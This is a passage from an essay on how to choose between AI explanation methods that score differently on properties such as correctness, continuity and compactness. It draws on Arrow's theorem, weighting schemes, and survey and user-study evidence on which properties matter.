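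Gipiškis and Kurasova accept that the card will achieve little unless people use it. They suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to the checklists that large conferences already require. They also accept that the card can't settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. It also wouldn't prevent the manipulation on the chest X-rays, because it accompanies the paper that introduces a metric, not each later comparison that uses the metric. Two researchers could cite the same card for the deletion test, choose different baselines, and report different winners.

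## Choosing between explanations that excel on different properties

Suppose a lender has picked one metric for each property, fixed the settings in advance and published them. The lender still has to decide which explanation to give an applicant, and a short argument suggests that the scores can't settle it:

1. The properties are distinct, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another.
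2. Different explanations do best on different properties.
3. The scores have no common unit, so nobody can set a loss on one property against a gain on another.
4. The scores therefore don't produce an overall ranking unless someone judges how much each property matters.

If the argument is right, splitting explanation quality into properties replaces one vague question with several clear ones, but answering them doesn't determine which explanation to choose.

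### How far the argument holds

The loan model supports the claim that the properties are distinct. S agrees with the loan officer but is false, and a constant explanation is stable whatever model the lender uses. But the headings on published lists overlap more than this suggests. In Co-12, for example, one deletion test counts towards correctness, completeness and compactness. An evaluator who reports that test under all three headings and averages the scores counts one result three times.

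Different explanations also do best on different properties. The table shows how the four attributions score on three properties, with infidelity averaged over all seven combinations of removed features.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Features named (fewer is better) | Overlap with the first loan officer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.14 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 0.29 | 2 | 0 |
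| R | 3.71 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 15.71 | 1 | 1 |

No attribution is best on all three properties. P beats Q on infidelity and ties with it on the other two, so P *dominates* Q, and we can prefer P to Q without deciding which property matters most. None of P, R and S dominates another.

Dominance depends on the metric, though. If the analyst removes one feature at a time, Q's infidelity is 0 and P's is 0.17, so Q dominates P instead. Dominance also becomes rarer as evaluators add properties, because an otherwise weaker explanation may score better on one of them.

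The columns have different units: squared points of credit score, number of features, and share of overlap. Many other metrics aren't directly comparable even though they run from 0 to 1, because 0.1 on a correlation is not equivalent to 0.1 on an overlap.

The argument is therefore sound wherever neither explanation dominates the other. But the judgement it calls for can draw on evidence rather than taste alone. Whether refused applicants need stable reasons more than short ones depends partly on what they do with the reasons, which researchers can study.

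### How an average can mislead

An evaluator who wants a single winner might rescale each property so that the worst method tested gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the results. Suppose method A scores 0.90 for correctness and 0.40 for continuity, and method B scores 0.70 and 0.60. The winner then depends on which third method is in the comparison:

| Third method's scores | A, rescaled | A's average | B, rescaled | B's average |
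|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.50) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (0.75, 1) | 0.88 |
| (0.65, 0.00) | (1, 0.67) | 0.83 | (0.20, 1) | 0.60 |

The winner changes from B in the first row to A in the second, although the scores of A and B stay the same. The third method is not a serious candidate, because B dominates it in both rows.

Rescaling affects the result because it divides each score by the range of scores on that property. In the first row, correctness has a range of 0.80 and continuity a range of 0.20, so a gain in continuity counts four times as much as the same gain in correctness. In the second row, the ranges are 0.25 and 0.60, so a gain in correctness counts 2.4 times as much as the same gain in continuity. The evaluator meant to weight the properties equally, but the third method weighted them unequally.

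Discarding dominated methods first doesn't solve the problem. A third method survives that step whether it scores (0.95, 0.00), which makes A the winner, or (0.00, 0.65), which makes B the winner. Ranks have a similar fault. Klein and colleagues converted scores to ranks in LATEC, but averaging such ranks over correctness and continuity would put B ahead of A in the first row of the table and tie them in the second.

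Without any rescaling, A and B tie with an average of 0.65, but the tie depends on the formulas behind the scores. Suppose the continuity scores come from 1 / (1 + drift), the formula of the Explanation Reliability Index, so that A's drift is 1.5 and B's is 0.67. Another researcher might square the drift first, which never changes which of two methods ranks higher on continuity. A and B would then score 0.31 and 0.69 on continuity, and B would have the higher average.

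A better approach is to set the ends of each scale in advance, for example by giving 0 to a random explanation and 1 to a known correct one. A method's score then doesn't depend on which other methods are in the comparison. The choice of endpoints still determines how much each property counts, but the evaluator makes that choice openly and before seeing the scores.

### Arrow's theorem

The problem with the third method is an instance of one that economists have studied since 1951, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet four modest conditions at once. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists share criteria such as accuracy and simplicity but can reasonably weigh them differently, so no single rule for choosing between theories is correct. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applies Arrow's proof to this choice by treating each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories.

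The same analogy works if the voters are properties and the candidates are explanation methods. Arrow's conditions then become:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces an overall ranking however the individual properties rank the methods.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every property ranks one method above another, so does the rule.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single property gets its way every time it prefers one method to another.
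- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two methods depends only on how the properties order those two.

With three or more methods, no rule meets all four conditions. The rescaled average violates the last one because replacing the third method changes the overall order of A and B, even though A still ranks above B on correctness and below B on continuity.

Choosing by a majority of properties can also fail to produce an overall ranking. Suppose three methods rank A, B, C from best to worst on correctness, B, C, A on continuity, and C, A, B on compactness. A is better than B on two of the three properties, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two, so no method comes out on top. Majority rule does work when a lender has only two methods to compare.

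Okasha points out that this result is more worrying than Kuhn's view. Kuhn thought scientists had many acceptable rules and no neutral way to choose among them, whereas Arrow's theorem implies that no acceptable rule exists.

The most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information. Arrow's voters only rank the candidates, without reporting how far apart they are. The economist Amartya Sen showed that acceptable rules exist when voters report numbers that can be compared to some extent between voters. Okasha notes that a limited kind of comparison is enough. If each criterion has a natural zero and no negative values, percentage changes are comparable, so it makes sense to say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate.

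For explanations, this would allow an evaluator to multiply the scores instead of adding them. A's product is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and B's is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, so B ranks higher regardless of which other methods are compared. Changing the unit of either property would multiply every method's product by the same number, so the ranking would stay the same. But someone who cares more about correctness could square that score first, which puts A ahead, 0.32 to 0.29. This rule meets the conditions equally well. As Okasha says of theories, escaping Arrow's problem brings back Kuhn's, in which many rules are acceptable and there is no way to choose between them.

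Multiplication also works badly for some metrics. The correlation with single deletions can be negative, and for S it is. Infidelity and maximum sensitivity have natural zeros, but zero is their best score. If an evaluator multiplied the two, any constant explanation would get a perfect 0, however false it was.

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) doubts that scientists often have information this rich. A statistician can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s who asked whether genes were made of protein or DNA had no parameters to count. Stegenga adds that criteria measured on different kinds of scale can't be compared until they share one. In a reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) agrees that scientists often lack the information but rejects the demand for a shared scale, since comparing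 percentages doesn't require one.

Evaluators can measure some properties of an explanation, such as length and running time, on scales with natural zeros and meaningful ratios. For others, such as coherence or context, they may have nothing better than users' opinions about which explanation suits them more, and Stegenga's doubts apply in full.

Okasha also considers the objection that some criteria are *rigid*. If one theory is simpler than another, it could hardly have been otherwise, so a rule needn't handle cases in which the order is reversed. Compactness is also rigid. P names two features and R names one regardless of the lender's model, while their order on correctness depends on the model. Okasha accepts the objection but notes that impossibility results often still hold when some cases are ruled out. For two criteria, one rigid and one not, the general question was still open in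 2015. The economist John Weymark had found an acceptable rule for the case where neither criterion has ties, but he had also shown that among any three theories, one criterion alone must determine the order of at least one pair.

Arrow's theorem supports the argument about properties less than it first appears to, because it rules out good methods of combining rankings alone, and most metrics also provide scores. Researchers should publish the scores as well as the ranks, because the ranks discard information that readers need to choose between explanations.

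### Alternatives to averaging

*Minimum thresholds* avoid trade-offs by rejecting any explanation that scores below a set minimum on any property. Adding or removing other methods from the comparison doesn't change whether an explanation passes, but changing the thresholds can. Requiring at least 0.80 for correctness and 0.30 for continuity admits only A, requiring 0.60 and 0.50 admits only B, and requiring 0.80 and 0.50 admits neither.

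Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation, but some thresholds have an independent justification. An attribution should beat a random ranking and change when someone scrambles the model. An American rule requires a lender's reasons to relate to factors the lender actually scored, which excludes S, however short and believable it is.

The evaluator can also replace the numbers with grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes this as a way to avoid the impossibility result for theories, and Boyer Kassem (2026) also uses grading in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Suppose a score of at least 0.80 is "good", 0.50 to 0.80 is "fair" and anything lower is "poor". A is then good on correctness and poor on continuity, and B is fair on both. The grades mean the same thing whichever methods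 are compared. But somebody has decided that "fair" continuity is worth as much as "fair" correctness, and the evaluator still needs a rule for combining the grades, because B wins if the methods are judged by their worst grade and A wins if they are judged by their best.

With a *fixed order of priority*, the most important property decides and the others only break ties. Okasha calls this a serial dictatorship because it drops the condition that no single criterion always prevails. For theories, the natural first criterion is fit with the data, but data contain noise, and a theory that also fits the noise may be a bad one. Metrics for explanations are noisy too, yet if correctness comes first, an explanation that scores 0.901 on correctness and 0 on continuity beats one that scores 0.900 on both.

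If an evaluator compares methods on correctness first and uses continuity to break ties, counting small differences in correctness as ties can produce a cycle. Suppose three methods score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 on correctness and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on continuity, and differences in correctness of less than 0.05 count as ties. The second method beats the first on continuity, and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third on correctness, because their difference of 0.08 is too large to count as a tie.

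A priority order is easier to defend if some properties are more basic than others. Dembinsky and colleagues regard fidelity as fundamental and cite the number of fidelity metrics as support, but there are so many partly because no metric is accepted. A better reason to treat correctness as basic is that an explanation that is false of the lender's model doesn't become useful by being short or stable, while a correct explanation that is too long is still a starting point for a shorter one. This justifies requiring a minimum level of correctness before considering other properties, but it doesn't justify preferring every further gain in correctness to any gain in another property.

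*Weights* make the trade-off explicit. If correctness has a weight of w and continuity a weight of 1 − w, A scores 0.4 + 0.5w and B scores 0.6 + 0.1w, so A scores higher whenever w is above 0.5. Reporting this break-even point is more useful than reporting only which explanation scores higher, because readers can decide whether their own weight for correctness is above or below it.

Weighted averages can also rule out a balanced method that many people would choose. Suppose three methods score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two properties. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but the third loses at every possible weight because one of the others always has a weighted average of at least 0.5.

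The last option is to report all the scores as a *profile* and leave the choice to the reader. This avoids hiding a judgement inside a formula, but a lender can't send an applicant a profile in place of an explanation. Drawing the profile as a radar chart, as Nauta and colleagues suggest, can also bring back a misleading total, because readers will notice the area of the shape, which depends on the order of the axes. With four properties, an explanation that scores 1 on two of them and 0 on the others has an area of 0.5 if those two are on adjacent axes, and no area if they are on opposite ones. A table or a bar chart avoids this problem.

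These options work best together. An evaluator can apply the thresholds that are independently justified, discard dominated methods, and then report the remaining profiles with their break-even weights.

### Testing the parts of a system separately

Some conflicts between properties arise because evaluators test an explanation system only as a whole. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) proposes testing its parts separately. The paper distinguishes the algorithm that extracts information from a model, the chart or sentence that presents the information, and the process of communicating it to a person. The algorithm may itself have several parts. For example, LIME has one that turns the input into features a person can understand, one that samples similar inputs, and one that generates the explanation.

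Sokol and Vogt compare their proposal to software testing, in which engineers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole application, and finally check whether it meets its users' needs. Automated tests can check most of what the algorithm does, but only people can test whether a presentation works, and they should test it in the setting where the lender will use it.

If applicants misread a bar chart of explanation P, the lender can replace the chart and keep P, so it doesn't have to choose between correctness and ease of understanding. The explanation and its presentation also need to be tested together, because separate tests can miss faults. For example, P may pass every test of correctness, and a letter that shows only the highest-scoring feature may be perfectly clear, but the letter would tell the applicant about income and leave out savings.

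The proposal doesn't help when two properties of the same part conflict, as when A has better correctness and B has better continuity. But Sokol and Vogt give a reason to check correctness first. They call an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one wasted effort. An applicant who acts on a convincing but false explanation may never find out that it was false, whereas a lender can redesign a letter it finds to be ineffective.

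They are sometimes too optimistic about how much testing can be skipped. They suggest that new algorithms for counterfactual explanations need only computational tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. But in the experiment by Liedeker and colleagues, most computed metrics had almost no relationship with how people rated counterfactuals. They also say that models with built-in explanations need only tests with people, since those explanations are truthful by design. Proszewska and Siddharth's results for graph networks suggest that the truthfulness of built-in explanations needs checking too.

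### Asking people which properties matter

If the right weights depend on what an explanation is for, researchers might obtain them by asking users. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of 12 criteria on a scale of 1 to 5. The experts considered six uses of an explanation: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting how a system behaves, learning about a subject, and auditing. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loans or medical diagnosis. The crowd workers considered only an investment assistant and skipped model improvement, since few had built a model. They first had to pass a short training exercise on what the criteria meant.

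Both groups rated faithfulness highest overall, with averages of 4.30 for experts and 4.38 for crowd workers. Next came stability and two qualities that researchers seldom measure: showing how uncertain the model is, and being open about the explanation's own limitations. Novelty, compactness and coherence were near the bottom. These are some of the combined ratings:

| Criterion | Assessing what a model can do | Supporting a decision | Learning about a subject | Auditing |
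|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |

This pattern makes sense, since an auditor wants full coverage and will accept a harder read, while someone getting to know a system will accept less coverage for an easier one. The experts' ratings varied with the use but not detectably with the application. If the application doesn't matter, one set of weights could serve both loans and medicine, but only about seven experts considered each application, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. The statistical evidence for variation by use is also hard to judge. The published test statistic of 3.351 is probably a misprint, because it doesn't fit its p-value of 0.038 and is identical to the statistic for another effect.

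Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights to compute a total for each use. With the ratings for faithfulness and stability as weights, A scores 0.67 for auditing and B scores 0.65. For learning about a subject, B leads by less than 0.001. The winner changes with the use, as it should, but the margins are tiny because people gave most criteria similar ratings. Even novelty, the lowest-rated criterion for auditing, was rated 2.73, so it would get more than half the weight of faithfulness.

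A weight sets how much of one particular score is worth giving up to improve another, such as how much continuity to give up for another 0.1 of correctness. The ratings can't supply these weights because participants rated faithfulness as an idea, without knowing whether a researcher would measure it by correlation or by infidelity, and the two measures need different weights. A researcher can use the ratings to decide which properties to test first for a given use, but not to determine how much of one property makes up for a lack of another.

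Stated priorities may also differ from what helps people. Liao and colleagues warn that their samples are small and that opinions may not match behaviour. The crowd workers rated coherence at only 3.71 overall, yet most participants in Naveed and colleagues' study preferred explanations that matched how people reason. Crowd workers also rated personalisation higher than experts did for assessing a system, at 4.28 compared with 3.63.

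### Measuring which properties help

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) measured performance rather than opinions. They built four kinds of attribution for models with known formulas. One kind was as correct as possible, and the other three had to be perfectly stable, short, or both, and then as correct as that requirement allowed. Correctness came second for these three, but the researchers still included it because the shortest possible explanation assigns zero to every feature and gives the user no information.

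They used three tasks:

- *Forbidden features*: decide whether the model used a feature that it shouldn't have.
- *Forward simulation*: predict the model's output.
- *Counterfactual simulation*: answer a "what if" question about whether the output would fall if one feature changed.

The researchers first tested the explanations on simulated users, each a small decision tree that learned a task from 10 examples. In one version of forward simulation, the simulated users could consider only the two highest-scoring features, to imitate people in a hurry. The simulations produced 17 differences between kinds of explanation, which the researchers then tested on people.

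Of the 287 participants recruited, 156 passed a comprehension check. Each participant did one task with one kind of explanation, leaving a median of 10 people per group. The tasks were about the health of imaginary aliens so that prior knowledge wouldn't influence the answers, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Participants studied 10 examples and then answered 30 questions.

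Seven of the 17 differences held among all participants, and none was reversed. The clearest result was for forbidden features, where the most correct explanation beat the other three. The model often relied on the forbidden feature only slightly, and the stable or short explanations could hide this. For forward simulation, the most correct explanation clearly beat the one that was both stable and short. For "what if" questions, the stable explanation beat the short one, but it beat the most correct one only among the top-scoring half of participants. Under time pressure, the short explanation beat the most correct one, again only among the top-scoring half.

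Nofshin and colleagues emphasise that 13 of the 17 differences held among the top-scoring half of each group, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. They chose the top half after seeing the scores, which left about five people per group. Keeping only the best scorers also narrows the spread within each group, so a chance difference between groups can look significant. The researchers also chose models with strong trade-offs, and on many of the test questions, the simulated users had succeeded only with the favoured explanation. The experiment shows that different tasks can favour different properties, but it doesn't measure how large the effects would be for a typical model.

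The stable explanation may have done better on the "what if" questions because it was more correct about large changes, rather than because the task favoured continuity over correctness. The model in that task had a steady trend with small ripples on top, as in the earlier example of x + 0.01 sin(100x). The explanation rated most correct followed the ripples near each input, while the stable one gave the trend, which better predicts the effect of a large change. An infidelity test that used changes as large as those in the questions would probably have rated the stable explanation as more correct.

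The participants' written strategies suggest another reason why stability may have helped. Several people given stable explanations ignored them and worked out rules from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues think that an explanation that never changes may be easier to ignore, which leaves people more attention for the examples. If so, stability helped without giving the participants useful information about the model.

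### What it would take to derive weights from a task

Scores on different properties have no common unit, but their effects on a task can be measured in one. Suppose an experiment found that raising correctness from 0.70 to 0.90 increased auditors' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and that raising continuity from 0.40 to 0.60 increased it by 5. If the two effects added together, A would be better than B for auditing by 10 points, and nobody would have to rate the importance of either property.

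To find such numbers, researchers need to test explanations at several levels of each property, not only the extremes that Nofshin and colleagues compared. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested several levels of correctness, but its comparison of the two highest was inconclusive. If more correctness stops helping beyond some point, no fixed weight can be right, and a threshold would be more accurate. Researchers also can't currently derive the weights reliably from users' ratings of explanations, because computed metrics predicted those ratings poorly in the experiment by Liedeker and colleagues.

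Even with good measurements of performance, people would still have to make some judgements. Two explanations might help auditors give the same number of right answers, but one might lead them to miss more discrimination and the other to raise more false alarms. The lender's regulator has to decide which error is worse. Combining the results of different tasks would also require someone to decide how much weight to give an applicant's needs relative to an auditor's. The lender can often avoid that decision by giving applicants and auditors different explanations.
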